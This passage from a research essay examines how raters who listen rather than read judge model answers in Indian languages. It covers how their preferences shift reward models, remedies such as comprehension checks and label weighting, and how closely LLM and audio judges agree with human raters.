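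Pariksha hid the models' names, which is the best protection against this kind of favouritism. Hiding them matters more when a developer pays to have its own model judged. Karya says its workers and subject experts are judging Claude's answers in seven Indian languages in a project with Anthropic. If raters in such a project know whose model they are judging, some may be too generous.

Even when the names are hidden, raters may favour whichever answer they think an educated person would prefer, such as one in formal language. A project could measure this by telling a random half of its raters that a coordinator will listen to their explanations and the other half that only a computer will process them, as long as both statements are true. If the first group chooses formal answers more often, some of its raters are choosing them to impress the coordinator.

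### Judging by ear

Some people have been rating recordings by phone, without any text, for more than a decade. *Sangeet Swara* (Vashistha et al., 2015) describes a voice forum that people in rural India called from basic phones to record songs and other cultural material and to judge each other's recordings. The service used these judgments to decide which recordings to play to more people. In this project and a follow-up, about 13,000 callers made 150,000 judgments of 6,000 recordings.

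That is more judgments than Pariksha collected, with an average of 25 per recording instead of three per item. So a rating system can work on a large scale when everything is in audio. But the callers judged songs, which people can enjoy without checking facts, and they didn't have to remember and compare two long answers. Many of the keenest users were also visually impaired. People who can't see a page may still be highly educated, so these users' success isn't direct evidence about people who never learned to read.

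A project that rated model answers in this way would need to change the service to pick answers at random instead of playing popular recordings more often. Favoring popular recordings suits a forum, but here it would give an answer with a few lucky early votes many more chances to collect others.

People can also do paid work by listening and speaking. Abraham and colleagues cite BSpeak, a marketplace where blind people in cities earned money by listening to English recordings and repeating them aloud for software to transcribe.

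Of Karya's own projects, Sanmati comes closest to collecting harm judgments. In it, 20,000 low-income women in eight Indian states helped identify gender bias in six languages, producing more than 15,000 sentences for a future test of bias in Indian-language datasets. These women resemble the people missing from other rating projects much more than Prolific's users do. However, Karya doesn't report their reading levels or whether they heard or read the sentences, and the women weren't choosing between model answers.

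Outside India, teams in Kenya and Ethiopia have begun to use Karya's platform, and Karya has run pilots in South Africa and Bangladesh. Its account covers recruitment, quality checks and pay, but not ratings of model answers. The 2026 study of Hausa and Fongbe translation did collect judgments in African languages. Its Fongbe evaluators were more confident listening than reading, so an app that played the answers aloud could help even educated Fongbe raters.

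## What the differences do to trained models

If a rating project plays its answers aloud and combines the listeners' ratings with a larger set from readers, the listeners might still have almost no influence on the trained model. Whether they should have more depends on why they disagree with the readers.

### How a minority disappears

In an invented example, readers choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and listeners choose it 40% of the time. If readers supply 90% of the labels, the pooled rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40%, or 67%. The reward gap that best fits a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so here it is ln(0.67 / 0.33), or 0.71 in favour of A.

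| Share of labels from listeners | Choices for A | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 0 |
| All | 40% | −0.41 |

Adding one listener for every nine readers narrows the reward model's gap between the two answers from 0.85 to 0.71, but the model still favours the answer that most listeners like less. It favours the other answer only when listeners supply more than two thirds of the labels.

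Training the main model can then exaggerate the preference. In theory, optimal training under the usual drift penalty multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A rather than B by exp(gap / β), where β is the penalty's weight. If the model starts out writing each answer half the time and β is 0.2, a gap of 0.71 leads it to write A 97% of the time. With labels from listeners alone, it would write A 12% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a real reward model learns from many prompts at once, but a two-to-one split among raters can still become nearly uniform behaviour in the model.

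A simple correction to the readers' labels wouldn't solve this. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt, and the length difference between the two answers explained only about 5% of that variation.

### A cutoff that discards listeners

Listeners lose more influence than readers if the developer uses a single cutoff to turn slider scores into labels. In the same experiment, the median gap behind a choice was 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners. With a cutoff of 34 points, about half of the readers' decisions would still count as preferences, but more than half of the listeners' decisions would become ties. The listeners' share of ties would probably be about 70%, assuming their gaps follow an exponential distribution, which fits their mean of 28 and median of 20.

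If training ignores ties, listeners who made 10% of the decisions supply only about 6% of the labels. In the invented example, they would then have to make up 77% of the pool instead of 67% to change the sign, assuming the remaining choices split the same way.

Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting a separate cutoff for each modality and each way of producing the speech. Cutoffs of 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers would keep about half of each group's decisions. The gap varied between voices, so a new voice would need its own pilot. A pilot with 100 prompts and nine listeners per prompt would take 34 hours and cost about $410 at the experiment's rate of $12 an hour.

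A 20-point gap in audio may not be as strong a preference as a 34-point gap in text. If answers sound more alike than they look, a lower cutoff for audio would include weak preferences. Asking raters to name a winner avoids the need for a cutoff. Listeners and readers seem to use ties in much the same way, since both groups scored tied answers less than 4 points apart on average. Broukhim and colleagues prefer scores because researchers can adjust them for order effects afterwards, but a project can collect both with one extra click.

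### How many raters, and at what price

The formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also shows how many raters a project needs. Solved for k, it is

k = R × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − R))

where R is the target reliability and ICC is the figure for a single rater. The table uses the experiment's single-rater ICCs, times and pay, and leaves out platform fees.

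| Target reliability | Listeners needed (ICC 0.31) | Cost per pair | Readers needed (ICC 0.24) | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | $1.36 | 4 | $1.05 |
| 0.75 | 7 | $3.17 | 10 | $2.63 |
| 0.80 | 9 | $4.08 | 13 | $3.42 |

Listeners take 72% longer per pair than readers, but audio needs fewer raters for the same reliability, so total rater time rises by only 20% to 30%. Listeners may not be more consistent than readers, though, because the difference between the two ICCs could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If they aren't, audio takes the full 72% more rater time. Choosing the better answer in a pair will also take more raters than the table shows, because part of the ICC comes from differences between prompts.

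To save money, Broukhim and colleagues suggest having a language model score both answers first. A single human rating matched the full panel's winner 76% to 78% of the time on prompts where the model's two scores were furthest apart, compared with 49% to 52% where they were closest. The researchers therefore propose using two raters instead of three on the prompts with the widest gaps. This would save a third of the cost on those prompts, which are only a fifth of the total, so the overall saving would be about 7%.

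### Error or a real difference

A larger panel helps if the raters' errors are random, but guessing alone can't explain the listeners' 40% in the invented example. If listeners want the same thing as readers but sometimes lose track and guess, their rate will fall from 70% towards 50%, but not below it.

Listeners can reverse readers' preferences because they miss content. Suppose readers choose response A over response B 70% of the time, and A contains a warning about bacteria that 60% of listeners miss. If those listeners choose A only 20% of the time and the rest choose it as often as readers do, listeners choose A 40% of the time overall (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70%). Adding more listeners then makes the reversal more likely, because a single listener picks B 60% of the time, but a majority of nine independent listeners picks it 73% of the time.

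Listeners may also hear everything and still prefer B, perhaps because A takes twice as long to play. In that case, their preference isn't a mistake, and a voice assistant that gives them A serves them badly.

A comprehension question after each choice can help tell these last two cases apart. If the listeners who caught the warning choose A 70% of the time, the others probably missed something that mattered. If they still choose it only 40% of the time, listeners probably want something different. The test isn't perfect, because people who catch the warning may also be better educated or more patient, which may give them different tastes.

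Real disagreements can mix error and taste. In the PRISM experiment, listeners preferred a wrestling storyline that broke off early and crowned its champion too soon. One listener noticed "glitch sounds" but thought the answer told "a much better story", which is a matter of taste. Broukhim and colleagues suspect that listeners missed the early crowning because a plot is hard to check over 72 seconds of narration. Missing it would be an error. For the film recommendation, the readers' scores, not the listeners', were misleading for a spoken product, because voice assistant users couldn't skip the invented dialogue.

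### What raters are for

Whether a developer should correct the listeners or follow them also depends on why it asked for their opinion. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. As extensions of the developer, they apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge, and it can overrule them whenever it disagrees. As sources of evidence, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about facts or about what a community thinks. As authorities, they have a say because of who they are, and the developer has reason to act on their verdict even if it isn't convinced they are right.

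Applied to listeners, these roles lead to different decisions:

| Role of raters | A listener who missed the warning | A listener who heard it and still prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Overrule them if the developer wants A | Overrule them if the developer wants A |
| Evidence about facts | Give their verdict little weight | Check whether they know something about the facts |
| Evidence about preferences | Find out what they would want if they had heard it | Count their verdict in full |
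| Authority | Play the answer again, then count their verdict | Count their verdict in full |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers makes sense on that view, but it would defeat the purpose if the raters were supposed to represent the public.

The case for treating raters' judgments as evidence is strongest when an answer can be wrong. For example, rice left out for two days is unsafe even if many listeners like an answer that recommends eating it. Treating raters as an authority is easier to justify when reasonable people disagree and no fact settles the matter, because if only developers decide such questions, a small group imposes its preferences on everyone else.

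Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority, and that a group of raters gains it only if its members are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. Recruiting a few hundred people through Prolific or Karya doesn't meet those conditions.

The roles also affect how a project should check its labels. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is a sensible test when they are all applying one standard, but not when the aim is to record a range of views. The reliability table is still useful for preferences because a project, like a pollster, needs enough people to estimate how opinion is split, even if they disagree. The project should then report the split instead of just the winner.

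Coyne mainly recommends asking raters separate questions instead of one question that covers everything. For the cooked rice answers, a developer could ask people with time to check whether the storage advice is right, and ask listeners which of two correct answers they would rather hear. This would keep a missed warning from being counted as a preference. Someone must still decide how to weigh accuracy against ease of listening, which Coyne leaves open. The argument is conceptual, and Coyne calls for experiments on whether different instructions change how raters approach the task.

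### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to capture a real difference is to have people rate answers in the format users will receive. The prompt-by-prompt shifts in the PRISM experiment support this, as do the improvements Cho and colleagues got from listeners' choices. However, each rating takes 72% longer. The main objection is that the labels will include listeners' mistakes as well as their tastes. Gaiser and Utz found that people believed wrong answers slightly more when they heard them. A company building a voice assistant could therefore ask listeners to judge length and tone, and readers to check the facts.

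Randomizing the order of the answers costs almost nothing and removes order effects from the average. These are usually small. The average recency effect in the Gallup telephone surveys, for example, would add only about 0.04 to a reward gap. Each individual label still carries the effect, but if the software records the order, the reward model can include a term for it:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + c × s)))

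Here s is 1 if A came last and −1 if A came first. Training estimates c, the size of the order effect, along with the rewards. A single c may be too simple if raters with little schooling favor the last answer more strongly than other raters do.

Comprehension checks are the best way to keep raters from missing content. A 15-second question would add 11% to a listener's time on each pair and 19% to a reader's. Ordinary attention checks are a poor substitute, because a rater who can spot nonsense may still miss one dangerous sentence. In the PRISM experiment, 13% of listeners and 9% of readers failed an attention check by preferring a nonsensical answer.

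Removing everyone who fails a comprehension check would be a mistake. Suppose half the raters read slowly, and 40% of them fail compared with 10% of fluent readers. Excluding the failures would cut slow readers from 50% of the pool to 40%, and the slow readers who remained would be those who had the least trouble. It would be better to replay the answer for raters who fail, let them reconsider, and keep both verdicts.

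Developers can't correct for differences in reading level or format that they haven't recorded. The rating software either displays or plays each answer, so it can store the format with each label at almost no cost. A two-minute reading test costs 40 cents per rater at $12 an hour, and each rater takes it only once. The test does raise privacy concerns, because some people would find it humiliating and a platform could use low scores to turn them away. Storing a broad reading level separately from the rater's name would reduce that risk.

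With these records, a developer can weight the labels to match the people who use the product. Suppose half the users listen, but only 100 of 1,000 labels come from listeners. Each listener's label then needs nine times the weight of a reader's. In the invented example, this weighting reduces the gap to 0.20 but makes the estimate noisier. The effective number of labels, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 1,000 to 360.

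Coyne describes two alternatives to fixed weights. Jury learning models each rater and lets the developer choose which groups decide and in what proportions. Another method gives priority to whichever group the model currently fits worst. In the example, taking this second method to its limit would give both answers the same reward, a gap of 0, however many raters each group had. That is fair to the two groups in one sense, but neither group's preferred answer gets the higher reward.

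Separate reward models avoid the compromise, as does a single reward model that receives the format as an input. The reward gap would be 0.85 for text and −0.41 for speech. Both approaches need more data from the smaller group, since 100 listeners' labels on one pair would give a 95% confidence interval for the speech gap of about −0.8 to almost 0. Separate rewards suit speech and text because the output format is already set when the software answers. They suit literacy less well because the software would have to infer someone's reading level and might give them a condescending answer, so it is safer to let people ask for a simpler or spoken answer.

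None of this helps if the raters all read well, so some projects will need to recruit people who don't. Working with an organization that serves low-income communities isn't enough to find them. For Samiksha's pilot, Hamna and colleagues recruited workers who had already recorded or transcribed speech for Karya, and nearly all were well educated. They planned to recruit more broadly as the project grew. The pilot paid 20 rupees per evaluated answer, and finding people who can't read would add the cost of local coordinators and in-person training.

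Recruiting them and then pooling everyone's labels would achieve little, as the invented example shows. It could also mislead the public. Coyne warns against describing raters as independent experts or representatives when the developer's choices still determine the result, because doing so makes the developer seem less responsible for it.

### Language models in place of raters

These remedies take human time, which makes LLM judges attractive. Judges do well on some narrow tasks in Indian languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a judge labelled whether models had refused a request, and native speakers reviewed 320 of its labels in each language. They agreed with 93% to 96% of the labels in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. In Telugu, they agreed with 79%, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

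In *Script Gap* (2025), an automated judge assessed whether a medical model had understood patients' messages in six South Asian languages written in Roman letters. The judge agreed with people 86% of the time in a check of only 20 messages per language.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of earlier studies, reports a comparison across Indian languages in which the kappa between human raters and an LLM judge was 0.49 for paired choices and 0.31 for single-answer scores. Agreement on the scores was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Yet the judge's ranking of models was close to the human one, with a Kendall's tau of 0.76 (the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders).

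A judge can rank two models correctly even when many of its labels are wrong. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60% of 1,000 prompts, and a judge agrees with the human verdict 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge will prefer X on about 54% of prompts, which is almost always enough to rank X first. But a reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn from a dataset in which 30% of the labels are wrong.

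In Samiksha, people and judges even ranked the models differently. Bhat and colleagues report a tau of 0.27, so the two put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order. With only 14 models, chance could easily produce that result. They disagreed most over GPT-5, which the judges ranked first both in single scores and in pairs. People ranked it last in single scores but not in pairs, so much of the disagreement may come from how they responded to the list of faults.

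Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people. Samiksha's judges agreed with each other on 92% of comparisons, perhaps because they had similar tendencies. Showing a judge examples of human ratings can improve its agreement with people. When Bhat and colleagues did this with Sarvam-M, its tau with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. But they used only examples on which both human raters had fully agreed, so the examples offered little guidance on answers that people disagree about.

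LLM judges aren't always more reliable in languages with more training data. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found them less reliable in Hindi than in Tamil or Telugu. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, they agreed with people as well in languages with little data as in those with plenty. This may be partly because grammar has clearer standards than helpfulness. Sitaram, in *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, reports that LLM judges consistently overestimated how well models did in Indian languages, and advises using these judges sparingly and only after comparing them with human raters.

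Models that judge audio can also reproduce the preferences of people who read text. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) turned text conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, into speech. An audio model's ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, which was based on votes on the text. If listeners would have ranked the chatbots differently, such a high correlation would count against the audio model as a judge.

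The same study had a better test, in which people judged 13 systems that speak. The best model judge's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at 0.91. Audio models did much worse on individual clips. Even when given examples, one picked the faster of two recordings 55% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

Audio judges also have their own biases. All four models that Manakul and colleagues tested favoured longer spoken answers when people had called a tie, and three favoured the first answer they received. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), three of five judges favoured happy speech over neutral speech, while 15 human listeners were more divided. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that several audio models keep much of their test scores when researchers remove the audio. A judge could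 therefore seem to evaluate speech while relying mostly on the text of the question.

Length bias also depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested text judges, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones. Samiksha's judges gave shorter answers higher scores on average. Switching judges could therefore change the length of a trained model's answers even if users' preferences stayed the same.

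Even a change of voice may matter. In the PRISM experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores correlated with listeners' scores at 0.72 for the original voice and at 0.53 to 0.60 for the three others. However, 30 prompts are too few to be sure that the voice caused the difference.

A developer who wants to use a judge on spoken Telugu answers should test it on spoken Telugu answers, with the same rating question and the same kind of voice. With 200 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A second human panel should rate the same pairs, to show how often people agree with each other. If the product is for people who can't read, both panels should include some of them, because a judge that agrees with educated readers may not agree with people who can't read.
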